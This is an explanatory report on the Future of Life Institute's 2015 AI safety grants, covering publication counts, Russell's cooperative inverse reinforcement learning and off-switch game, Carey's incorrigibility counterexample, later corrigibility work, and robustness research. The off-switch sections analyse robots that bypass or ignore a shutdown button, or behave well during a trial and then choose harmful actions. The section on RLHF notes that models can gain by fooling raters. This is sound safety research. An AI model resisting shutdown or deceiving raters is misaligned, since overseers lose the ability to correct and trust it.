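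The other small projects have fewer recorded results from their first year. Seth Baum's $100,000 project aimed to map the steps by which people might build superintelligence, using fault trees, which engineers use to trace how a failure can happen. Owen Cotton-Barratt received $119,670 to model which kinds of AI safety work give the best return. He presented his ideas at a workshop in Oxford and concluded that the model should separately treat scenarios in which one actor gains a decisive advantage. Michael Wooldridge's team used its $125,000 to work towards a code of ethics for AI research, and Paula Boddington wrote two papers for the project. Michael Webb received $76,318 to study taxes and subsidies in a fully automated economy, and FLI lists no publication or talk from his project.

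### Workshops and summer programs

FLI made four grants for conferences and education. The largest, $180,000, went to Wendell Wallach of Yale for three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. The first workshop, in April 2016, brought together 25 people from fields whose members seldom met, including staff from the Office of Naval Research and the World Economic Forum. Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a one-day summit on AI and jobs, which he planned to hold in Washington in spring 2017 so that policymakers and the heads of funding agencies would come.

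The other two grants were meant to bring new people into the field. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, received $111,757. It planned to run a workshop for 45 promising AI students on the biases that distort thinking about AI alignment, and to stay in touch with them afterwards. Jacob Steinhardt received $88,050 for SPARC, a CFAR summer program for exceptionally gifted high school students, with many classes on AI and two on its effects on society. Open Philanthropy thought both grants were likely to be valuable and later funded CFAR and SPARC itself. Neither program could have had much visible effect by 2016. A student who attended SPARC at 17, for example, would not finish a doctorate for about a decade.

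### The count of 43 papers

About a year and a half into the program, Open Philanthropy reported FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers. The "Selection of Publications" on FLI's page about the round also has 43 entries, but many of them had not been peer reviewed in the usual sense.

| How FLI lists the item | Items |
|---|---|
| Paper at a main conference or in a journal | 27 |
| Workshop or symposium paper | 8 |
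| Technical report, working paper or preprint | 7 |
| No venue or date | 1 |
| Total | 43 |

A fair count is probably around 30. Workshop organisers usually review submissions, though more lightly than main conferences do, and publishers later accepted some of the unreviewed papers, including Bostrom's. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Eric Nivel and colleagues, cannot have resulted from the grants, because it was issued as a Reykjavik University technical report in 2013, two years before FLI had any money to give. It is closely related to Bas Steunebrink's grant-funded work on self-improving systems, so he may have supplied it as background.

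Five other entries are papers from the main AAAI conference of February 2016, less than six months after the grants began. Researchers write and submit conference papers months ahead, so they had probably done much of this work before the first payment arrived.

In other ways, the count of 43 is too low. FLI compiled the list when most projects had one or two years left to run, and the list includes nothing later except one paper due in 2017. It also omits Roff's paper for the UN delegates and everything from AI Impacts, which published its findings as web articles. Only about eight entries come from the nine projects in policy, law, ethics and economics, which received 36% of the money. Judging the round by its papers would suggest that those projects did very little, which is wrong for Roff's at least.

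### The count of 87 workshops

FLI's other headline figure was 87 workshops that grantees had "organized and/or participated in". Its page describes about 16 workshops the grants helped fund and a little over 70 talks, panels and other appearances, so the figure almost certainly combines them. Many of the appearances were not workshops. Stuart Russell's 19 appearances include a colloquium at the physics laboratory CERN, a televised panel at Davos and three panels at a single Nobel event. Several grantees list the same colloquium series in Berkeley. Francesca Rossi's entries include a TEDx talk from April 2015, more than two months before FLI announced the grant winners.

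Open Philanthropy used the two figures only as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across AI safety ideas, and they are good enough for that. Within a year, grantees had raised the subject at most of the main AI conferences. Thomas Dietterich made robust AI the theme of his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in February 2016, and he spoke at a White House workshop on safe AI that June. The figures cannot show whether anyone in the audience changed what they worked on, or which talks the speakers would have given without a grant. Russell and Dietterich were already prominent and would have received many invitations to speak anyway.

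A count also gives a TEDx talk the same weight as a meeting that draws new researchers into the field. Open Philanthropy singled out one workshop as good for field-building, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, which Steinhardt and five others ran at a leading machine learning conference in June 2016. The workshop covered how to make classifiers withstand deliberate attacks and how to prove that a learned policy meets its specification. One organiser wrote afterwards that a research community was "coalescing nicely around these questions". Both judgements come from interested parties, since one came from an organiser and Steinhardt also advised Open Philanthropy.

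## Stuart Russell's Berkeley project on learning what people want

Stuart Russell's team at Berkeley received $342,727, the largest project grant of the 2015 round. The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* describes what he promised to do. He wanted a mathematical framework for value alignment, which means making an AI system's objective match what people want. He also wanted to know how the harm from a wrong objective depends on how good the machine is at making decisions, and how to allow for the limits of human and machine reasoning. For example, people have not yet cured cancer, but a machine that learns from their behaviour should not conclude that they don't care about curing it. The core of the project would be "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning".

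That extension appeared in June 2016, nine months after the grants began. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game Russell had proposed. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student, and Russell was one of his advisers and a co-author.

FLI was one of several funders. The acknowledgements also list a DARPA programme on complexity in scientific discovery, a contract with the Defense Sciences Office, an industry-linked Berkeley centre called Deep Drive, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Russell founded CHAI in 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. He had also been publishing on inverse reinforcement learning since 1998, so he would probably have written something like this paper without FLI's money, though perhaps later.

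### The game

Inverse reinforcement learning works out from someone's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing. This looks like a solution to value alignment, since a robot could watch people, infer what they want and then pursue it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with the standard method. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning may learn to want coffee for itself, rather than to get it for the person. This is easy to fix by always giving the robot the goal of serving the human's reward. The harder problem is that the method assumes people act as if nobody were watching. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee teaches the robot less than someone who explains the steps, shows it where the spare coffee is, and lets it practice, even if the first few cups are undrinkable.

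Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) therefore treats the situation as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Formally, it has these parts:

- a set S of states the world can be in
- a set of actions for each player
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where the true parameter θ stands for what the human wants
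- a reward function R(s, h, r; θ), where s is the state and h and r are the human's and the robot's actions
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The game starts with a randomly chosen state and value of θ. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so nobody has to program either behavior as a separate goal.

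Games like this are usually very hard to solve. When two cooperating players each have private information, each has to allow for everything the other may have seen, and the computation grows doubly exponentially. In CIRL the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start and which never changes. So we can imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, tells the robot what to do, and gives the human a rule with one action for each possible θ. This turns the game into a single-agent problem with a hidden state, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible θs. This also means the robot can forget the details of the past and keep only its current belief about θ.

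The coordinator still has many rules to choose from. With three human actions and ten possible θs, for instance, there are 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, rules for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth in computation by using the fact that the human already has full information. This made it possible to solve larger games, and in the solutions the human still taught and the robot still interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

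### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper uses a small game about office supplies to illustrate the value of teaching. The human moves once, making two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then moves once, making 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

A human who ignores the robot will make two of whichever item she prefers, or one of each if θ is exactly 0.5. If she makes two staples, the robot learns only that θ is below 0.5. It then does best to act as if θ were 0.25, the average of the remaining possibilities, and make 90 staples.

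Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly better.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Giving up 0.02 on her own turn gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554). At these limits, 92 of her preferred item would be worth exactly 51, the same as a mixed batch from both players.

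The example proves that expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach, but the benefit here is small. Teaching changes her choice for only about 11% of the possible values of θ, and it raises the total, averaged over all values, from 69 to about 69.3.

### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a larger problem, on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. In the first half of each game, the human steered while the robot watched. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and had to collect as much reward as it could. The rewards depended on either three or ten features of the map. Both the human and the robot were programs, so the experiment did not test how real people teach.

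This program demonstrated in two ways. As an expert, it maximised its own reward. As a teacher, it also tried to choose a path that showed the robot which features mattered, even if this reduced its reward. For each number of features, the researchers compared the two on the same 500 random sets of preferences. The robot used a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm throughout.

In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The teacher visited both high-reward areas, and the robot's estimate was much closer to the truth. Over the whole experiment, teaching did better on all three measures, including regret, which is the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true preferences. All the differences were highly statistically significant. Teaching worked best when the robot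 expected somewhat imperfect behaviour. A robot that expected pure randomness learned nothing, and one that expected perfection could not tell many sets of preferences apart.

The teaching program had information that people seldom have about which algorithm the robot was using. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell explained why this matters by noting that someone could, in principle, spell out their preferences in binary by stepping left and right in a maze, but only if the robot could interpret the code. He called this a "preference specification specification problem". The more the players rely on a shared code, the more information they can exchange, but the worse things can go if they have different codes in mind.

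### The off-switch game

When Russell gave talks about AI risk, he often heard that people could just turn off a misbehaving machine. He liked to answer that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, even if nobody programmed it to value survival. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a robot would still let people switch it off. The paper's acknowledgements include FLI and Open Philanthropy, along with CHAI, Deep Drive and the National Science Foundation.

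The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for her but is unsure what the action is worth to her.

Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10 to her, and switching off is worth 0. The table gives the robot's expected result when it is 60% sure the action is good and when it is 95% sure.

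| Robot's choice | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2 | 9 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time | 5 | 8.5 |

If the human never errs, waiting for her is always at least as good as the alternatives, because she stops the action only when it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working as long as it has any doubt. If the human can err, then in this simplified case waiting is better than acting alone only while her error rate is below the robot's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong. For example, a robot that is 95% sure will bypass a human who errs 10% of the time.

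The paper has a more general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π is the probability that the human allows the action, E[π′] is how strongly that probability rises, on average, with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Doubt on the robot's part and good judgement on the human's both favour waiting. A strong opinion on the robot's part counts against it.

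The robot should not always wait for human approval. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the child switch it off. Designers also can't just make a robot as doubtful as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose a sensible action to propose. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when it had as much doubt as the evidence justified, and extra doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

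*The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about her preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell-curve assumption and allows any belief and any pattern of human error. It shows that five statistics are enough to predict what the robot will do.

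Filan asked Hadfield-Menell whether the paper had convinced the sceptics. "Not really," he replied, saying they had moved on to other subjects. But he thought this paper and others like it had arguably made AI risk less taboo among researchers. That is believable but hard to check, since many other people were also raising the subject in those years.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The off-switch result depends on the robot having a sound model of what the human might want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others in Russell's group tested what happens without one, studying a robot that can decide whether to follow the orders it receives. If the human makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, a robot that infers the human's preferences does better than one that always obeys.

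They then gave the robot the wrong list of features. A robot given irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it should have but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot that was missing features became overconfident, disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if it had followed orders. Milli and colleagues recommended giving robots too many features rather than too few. They also suggested a trial period, ten orders long in their simulation, in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying.

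Ryan Carey, whose work MIRI supported, thought this was not enough. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Here θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. In 5% of games, the robot has the faulty formula and the risky action is worth −50. Averaged over all games, the human loses 2.5 per game this way, which is more than the 2 she can win in any game.

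Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The robot treats an instruction to shut down as evidence about θ, but the faulty formula makes the risky path look better whatever θ is. The robot therefore ignores her, even though it has the kind of uncertainty the theorem requires.

If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can get an average of 0.9 by first ordering the safe action and then shutting the robot down if it disobeys. This stops working if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button is available. Rewarding the robot for shutting down isn't a good fix, because a robot that is working properly would shut down too. Carey also showed that the trial period could fail, because a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one may predict every order perfectly during the trial and choose the bad action from then on.

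He concluded that a shutdown system should be small and simple enough to verify, and should work even when the rest of the program is badly wrong. He thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within CIRL, so his argument is against relying on uncertainty alone. That argument is hard to answer, because an off switch is mainly for cases where something has gone wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

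In his reply to Filan, Hadfield-Menell conceded that a robot should weigh up whether to defer only if its designers have done a good job of identifying what matters, as they perhaps can for a self-driving car. Otherwise it should defer, at least for a long initial period. He regarded these games mainly as a tool for analysis. He thought that building a current system as the solution to one would not "meaningfully reduce" existential risk, because the available methods could not track the right kinds of uncertainty.

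MIRI later raised a related objection, which it called "fully updated deference", that once a machine has learned all it can about what people want, it has no more reason to defer to them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection for general readers. Hadfield-Menell answered that people's preferences may change, and that a machine that had learned them correctly would not need an off switch. But, as in Carey's problem, a machine with a wrong model could also stop learning and be just as confident.

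### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call these problems assistance games. According to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, the new name avoids confusion with what "cooperative" means elsewhere in game theory.

For years, researchers could solve only tiny examples. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took on a much larger one, a version of the video game Minecraft in which an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Russell is a co-author, and an Open Philanthropy grant to CHAI helped fund the research.

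A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this because most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. One part of its neural network predicts the finished house, another predicts the human's next action, and the system uses both predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179.

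The researchers also tested AssistanceZero with real people, who built the same house alone and with different assistants. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. It also learned from corrections, so when a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them. This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, although most human goals, unlike a Minecraft house, have no definite plan to measure success against.

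Theoretical work has continued too. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by Russell, gave the first provably efficient learning methods for a human and an assistant who play repeatedly. In the long run, the pair can get at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint strategy would earn, and guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) returns to the weakness of expert demonstrations. If the best action for one goal is also a best action for another, a robot that assumes expert behaviour can never become certain which goal the human has, however reliably she acts.

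Research on the off switch has taken two directions. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, allowed for people's limited reasoning and again found that a machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences. Other researchers want a guarantee that the machine will accept shutdown, one that depends less on learning those preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original result applies only to a machine that is already trying to serve the human, which nobody knows how to ensure. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead uses a small set of separate utility functions to guarantee this in a version of the off-switch game.

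Anca Dragan, a co-author of both 2016 papers, has also worked on an assistant that doesn't need to infer a reward. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase users' ability to make the changes they want and to leave important decisions to them. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them.

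### How laboratories train their models

AI laboratories share Russell's premise that it is easier to learn what people want than to write it down, but they mostly use methods other than his. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, a language model first learns from examples to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then rank its answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists written critiques, automatic checkers and other models as further sources of supervision that laboratories can use.

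In RLHF, the human supplies scores but is not a player in the game. The model is rewarded for high ratings, so it can gain by fooling the rater. It also has little reason to ask what the user meant, because training usually rewards one answer at a time. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the human really wants, even if she never notices a mistake, and asking a question that clarifies her goal can lead to a higher reward later.

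Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with RLHF directly, because it is hard to rate a single Minecraft move such as a step to the left. They sketched how a laboratory could train a chatbot with an assistance game. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant couldn't see, and they would talk until the simulated user ended the conversation. Another model, given the task, would then judge whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge and reward the assistant for fixing bugs that the user had missed.

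They left this for future work, and Carey's objection would still apply. The simulated user and the judge would be substitutes for real people, so an assistant could learn to act on the substitutes' mistakes with great confidence.

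## Projects on machine learning that fails safely

In 2015 FLI funded three other projects on misplaced confidence, at Stanford, Oregon State University and the University of Illinois at Chicago. Researchers there studied what happens when a system that makes ordinary predictions, such as recognising an object in a photograph, is given data unlike anything it learned from.

Developers usually test a machine learning system on the same kind of data it was trained on, so a good score is weak evidence of how it will perform on other kinds. Davey (2018), in *How AI Handles Uncertainty*, gives the example of a self-driving car's image detector trained on clear, well-lit images. It might recognise objects 80% of the time by day but only 40% of the time on a rainy night. Worse, it can be just as confident at night. A human driver slows down on seeing something strange in the road, but the car has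 no reason to if its detector is confident in a wrong answer.

Statisticians call one version of this problem covariate shift. The inputs change, but the right answer for any particular input stays the same. For example, a pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian in the rain. The problem is harder when the new data include kinds of objects that were missing from the training data.

### Estimating errors without labels

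Percy Liang at Stanford received $255,160, the third-largest project grant of the round. He proposed systems that detect when their assumptions have failed and switch to a reasonable fallback, according to the Future of Life Institute's page about the grants. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) lists two papers from the first year, both about how a system can estimate its own reliability.

Researchers usually measure a model's error by comparing its answers with the correct labels, but in a new setting there may be no labels yet. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) showed how to estimate the error from unlabelled data. The main condition is that each input splits into three parts, or "views", that are independent of one another once the label is fixed.

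The idea is easiest to see with a yes-or-no question. Suppose three classifiers each look at a different view, and each is equally accurate whichever answer is right. If the first two have accuracies a₁ and a₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Three classifiers make three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. The accuracies can then be calculated without knowing any of the correct answers. For example, if the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. Two classifiers would give only one equation for two unknowns.

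Agreement rates alone cannot determine the accuracies, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same rates. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a model that has learned to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1. If the two labels swapped meanings, the change could not be detected from the unlabelled images. Their method picks the matching of labels that gives the model the highest estimated accuracy, which is correct as long as the model still gives the right label more often than the reverse one.

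The full method handles any number of classes and estimates the model's average loss, a measure that also penalises confident mistakes. For each view v, let M_v be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the average score the view gives to class i when the true class is j. Let π_j be the frequency of class j. If h₁ and h₂ are the lists of scores from the first two views, independence implies that

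E[h₁h₂ᵀ] = M₁ diag(π) M₂ᵀ

Similar equations hold for each view alone and for all three together. The left-hand sides are averages over unlabelled data, so an algorithm can solve for the tables and the frequencies. The expected loss is then

R = E[A] − Σ_j π_j Σ_v (M_v)_jj

where A depends only on the model and the input. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as many. It doesn't depend on how many parameters the model has, and the new data can be very different from the training data.

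Steinhardt and Liang tested this on handwritten digits. To make the three views independent, they built each image from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images and then estimated its error on 10,000 others, whose pixels they had dimmed by an amount that depended on the distance from the centre. The estimates were accurate across the whole range of distortion.

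They also used the unlabelled images to retrain the model. Retraining did worse than leaving the model alone when the images were only slightly distorted, but it did far better when they were more distorted, and came close to a model trained on labelled examples of the distorted images. Retraining generally worked even when the original model had learned from only 300 labelled images, though the results varied more.

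The paper's theory is strong, but the test was designed to suit the theory. Real photographs don't come in three independent parts, and Steinhardt and Liang called the independence assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. If the three classifiers were copies of one another, they would always agree, and the agreement formula would put their accuracy at 100% however often they were wrong. Steinhardt and Liang showed that the views could share some structure, such as different ways of writing a 4, but left open how to handle other kinds of partial dependence.

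### Answering only when every model agrees

Liang's other first-year paper, *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016), describes a stricter approach, in which a system either gives a guaranteed correct answer or declines to answer. If someone asks a computer how many painkillers to take, "don't know" is a much better answer than a wrong number. The system considers every model that fits the training data and answers only if they all give the same output.

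The task was to translate questions into database terms. Each word contributes a fixed set of terms, possibly none, but the training examples don't show which word contributes what. Take three examples:

- "cities in Iowa" means {city, IA}
- "cities in Ohio" means {city, OH}
- "area of Iowa" means {area, IA}

"Iowa" must mean IA and "Ohio" must mean OH. But the term "city" could come from either "cities" or "in", and "area" could come from either "area" or "of". That leaves four possible models, and the table shows each model's output for two new phrases.

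| Source of "city" | Source of "area" | "area of Ohio" | "area in Ohio" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cities | area | area, OH | area, OH |
| cities | of | area, OH | OH |
| in | area | area, OH | city, area, OH |
| in | of | area, OH | city, OH |

All four give the same result for "area of Ohio", so the system answers, although the phrase wasn't in its training data and the meaning of "of" is still undetermined. They give different results for "area in Ohio", so it doesn't answer. The first answer also follows from arithmetic. Adding "cities in Ohio" to "area of Iowa" and subtracting "cities in Iowa" gives "area of Ohio", and the same steps applied to the meanings give its meaning.

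With a realistic vocabulary there are far too many models to list, so Khani and colleagues allowed fractional contributions. This makes the set of models infinite, but its geometry lets the system check for agreement using only two models, one inside the set and a second picked at random nearby. If those two agree on an input, then with probability 1 all the others do too. The extra models can make the system decline to answer more often, but they can't make it answer incorrectly.

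On artificial data with 120 training examples, every answer was correct, even when the researchers corrupted some of the training outputs. An ordinary method that looked for the single best-fitting model made mistakes when the training examples were unrepresentative.

They then trained the system on 600 questions from GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about American geography, and tested it on the other 280. It found the right database terms for 70% of the test questions and the full database query for 59%, with no wrong answers. That is about 165 correct queries and 115 refusals. The best existing system had 91.1% precision and recall, or about 255 right and 25 wrong, though the comparison is rough because that system used more hand-designed features.

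The guarantee holds only if the true model is among those the system considers, and Khani and colleagues acknowledged that this was false for GeoQuery. The perfect score on GeoQuery is therefore an experimental result, and 165 correct answers in a row are consistent with a true error rate of nearly 2%. They suggested using the system as a first filter and having people answer the questions it declined. That seems sensible for a narrow task where mistakes are serious, but most users would not put up with a general assistant that refused 41% of their questions.

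### Detecting objects of an unknown kind

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State received $200,000 to study what he called "unknown unknowns", the parts of the world that a system's designers had not anticipated. He wanted a system to rule out unsafe actions first, then look for the most useful of the rest.

His team began with conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of possible labels guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* that the method achieved the chosen rate when every test image belonged to a class from the training data. The team then added new classes. With more training data, one algorithm assigned the unfamiliar objects to known classes with greater confidence. The team saw a similar effect when it gave small pictures from the computer game NetHack to a neural network trained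 to classify photographs. Collecting more of the same data would therefore not solve the problem, and could make it worse.

The team instead gave each object an anomaly score and raised an alarm if the score was too high. The researchers compared eight leading scoring algorithms and later rebuilt their benchmarks to test a wider range. The best was the isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each point is alone. Unusual points need fewer splits. Most of the algorithms learned surprisingly quickly, from about 500 to 2,000 examples, but then got worse with more data. The team published a theory explaining the fast learning and was still studying the decline.

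The next problem was choosing the threshold for raising an alarm. Nobody can collect labelled examples of every object that a car might fail to recognise, so Dietterich's team used a large unlabelled sample from the place where the system would work and an estimate of what share of that sample consisted of new kinds of object.

Suppose a sample has 10,000 objects and 1,000 of them (10%) are of unfamiliar kinds. In the labelled training data, 5% of familiar objects score above some threshold, so about 450 of the sample's 9,000 familiar objects should too. If 1,440 objects in the sample score above the threshold, the other 990 must be unfamiliar. The alarm therefore catches 99% of the 1,000 unfamiliar objects, even though nobody knows which ones they are.

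The team presented this method in 2018, and according to Kumar it was the first with a theoretical guarantee for detecting unfamiliar objects. Overestimating the share of new objects is safe, because it lowers the threshold and produces more alarms. But the guarantee covers only detection. Nearly a third of the alarms in the example are false, and with a weaker anomaly score most of them could be. The guarantee also depends on the sample being representative, so it doesn't cover a kind of object that first appears after the system is in use.

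A system also needs a safe action to take when the alarm goes off. Dietterich's rule of thumb was to remove energy from the system, for example by having a car slow down and pull over. Even this may cause a crash if the car brakes hard on an icy road.

### Preparing for the worst case

Brian Ziebart at the University of Illinois at Chicago wanted predictors to become less certain in unfamiliar situations. His proposal, described in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, starts from the worst case consistent with past observations.

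His method works like a game in which the predictor assigns probabilities to the labels, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the true labels to make the predictor's loss as large as possible. The opponent's choices must match certain statistics of the training data. This leaves it little freedom near the training examples, where the predictor can therefore be confident, but almost complete freedom far from them.

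This leads to caution, as an example with two labels shows. The loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true label. A predictor that gives one label 95% has a loss of only 0.07 if it is right but 4.3 if it is wrong, while one that gives each label 50% always has a loss of 1. Against an opponent who can choose the true label, the best prediction is 50%, which amounts to saying "I don't know".

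A predictor like this can easily be too cautious. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, found that when too few statistics constrained the opponent, the predictor could be certain about much of the training data but too uncertain about the new data. They used a standard technique called kernels to add a much richer set of constraints, and their method did better than competing methods on several public datasets. Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, instead let designers state which features of the data they expect to carry over to new conditions.

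Ziebart also worked on object detection, where a system draws a box around each object. People asked to draw a box around a man sitting in a car may disagree, because some include the parts of him that the car hides. His team added this kind of disagreement to the training data and counted a box as correct if it overlapped a human-drawn box by at least 70%. On one ImageNet task, Davey reports an improvement of more than 16% over the best method that simply added altered copies of the training images. This is evidence of better accuracy, but it doesn't show that the detector could detect its own errors, which was the original problem.

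### The workshops on reliable machine learning

The first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop took place in New York on 23 June 2016, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had performed well in the past would continue to do so with new and possibly hostile inputs. Participants discussed attacks on classifiers, proofs about learned policies, how to estimate cause and effect from medical records, and how to train systems to avoid large losses. They also recommended having a "red team" corrupt the data to see what fails.

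Steinhardt and Liang ran a second workshop in Barcelona that December with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Adrian Weller of Cambridge and David Duvenaud of Toronto. CSER, which co-sponsored it, counted 29 papers and valued the meeting as a place to publish safety research. The abstract, in NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, also includes the question of how to deploy autonomous systems on a scale that people cannot monitor, which is much closer to the long-term concerns behind FLI's programme. A third workshop followed in 2017. ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists its themes as robustness, adaptation to new situations, and awareness of change.

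### Whether the work needed this money

Most of these papers could have appeared at a machine learning conference without mentioning AI safety, so FLI may have only paid for research that would have happened anyway.

The objection is strong for Ziebart. He and Liu had published the basic worst-case method in 2014, a year before the competition. He also had a $500,000 National Science Foundation award for related research on adversarial machine learning, according to UIC Today's *Computer scientist honored with NSF CAREER award*. FLI's grant may have sped up his work, but it's hard to argue that the grant changed the work's direction.

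The Stanford case is less clear. Khani and colleagues thanked both FLI and the National Science Foundation, so FLI was not the only funder there either. But Steinhardt already took AI safety seriously before FLI announced its winners. His own list of writings, in *Jacob Steinhardt*, includes an essay on the short-term and long-term challenges of AI safety from June 2015, the month before the announcement. He would probably have worked on something similar without the grant.

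Dietterich's project is the most likely of these projects to have been new. He had not come to fear superintelligence, and when Musk announced his gift, he told Oregon State University that the most realistic risks were basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks. In the funder's press release, he said that the FLI grant would "launch" the work on unknown unknowns. Grantees often make such claims, and his team had already drafted a paper on its anomaly detection benchmarks. Still, the experiments with new classes and the alarm threshold follow directly from his proposal, and he continued to work on the subject for years.

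The objection is about what FLI's money changed, not whether the research is useful for safety. A system that can detect the limits of its knowledge is the kind of first step FLI had asked for.

### Later research on robustness

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), the published version of Dietterich's presidential address, set out eight ideas for coping with known and unknown unknowns. His Oregon State University research biography, *Thomas G. Dietterich*, includes later work on detecting images that lie outside a vision system's training data and describes systems that can detect their own limitations as a continuing theme.

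Liang's group then traced predictions back to the training data using influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example affects a particular prediction. Researchers can use them to find the examples behind a mistake. Open Philanthropy gave Liang a much larger grant in 2017. By 2022 he held a fellowship for work on assurance in an era that Schmidt Sciences describes as dominated by foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

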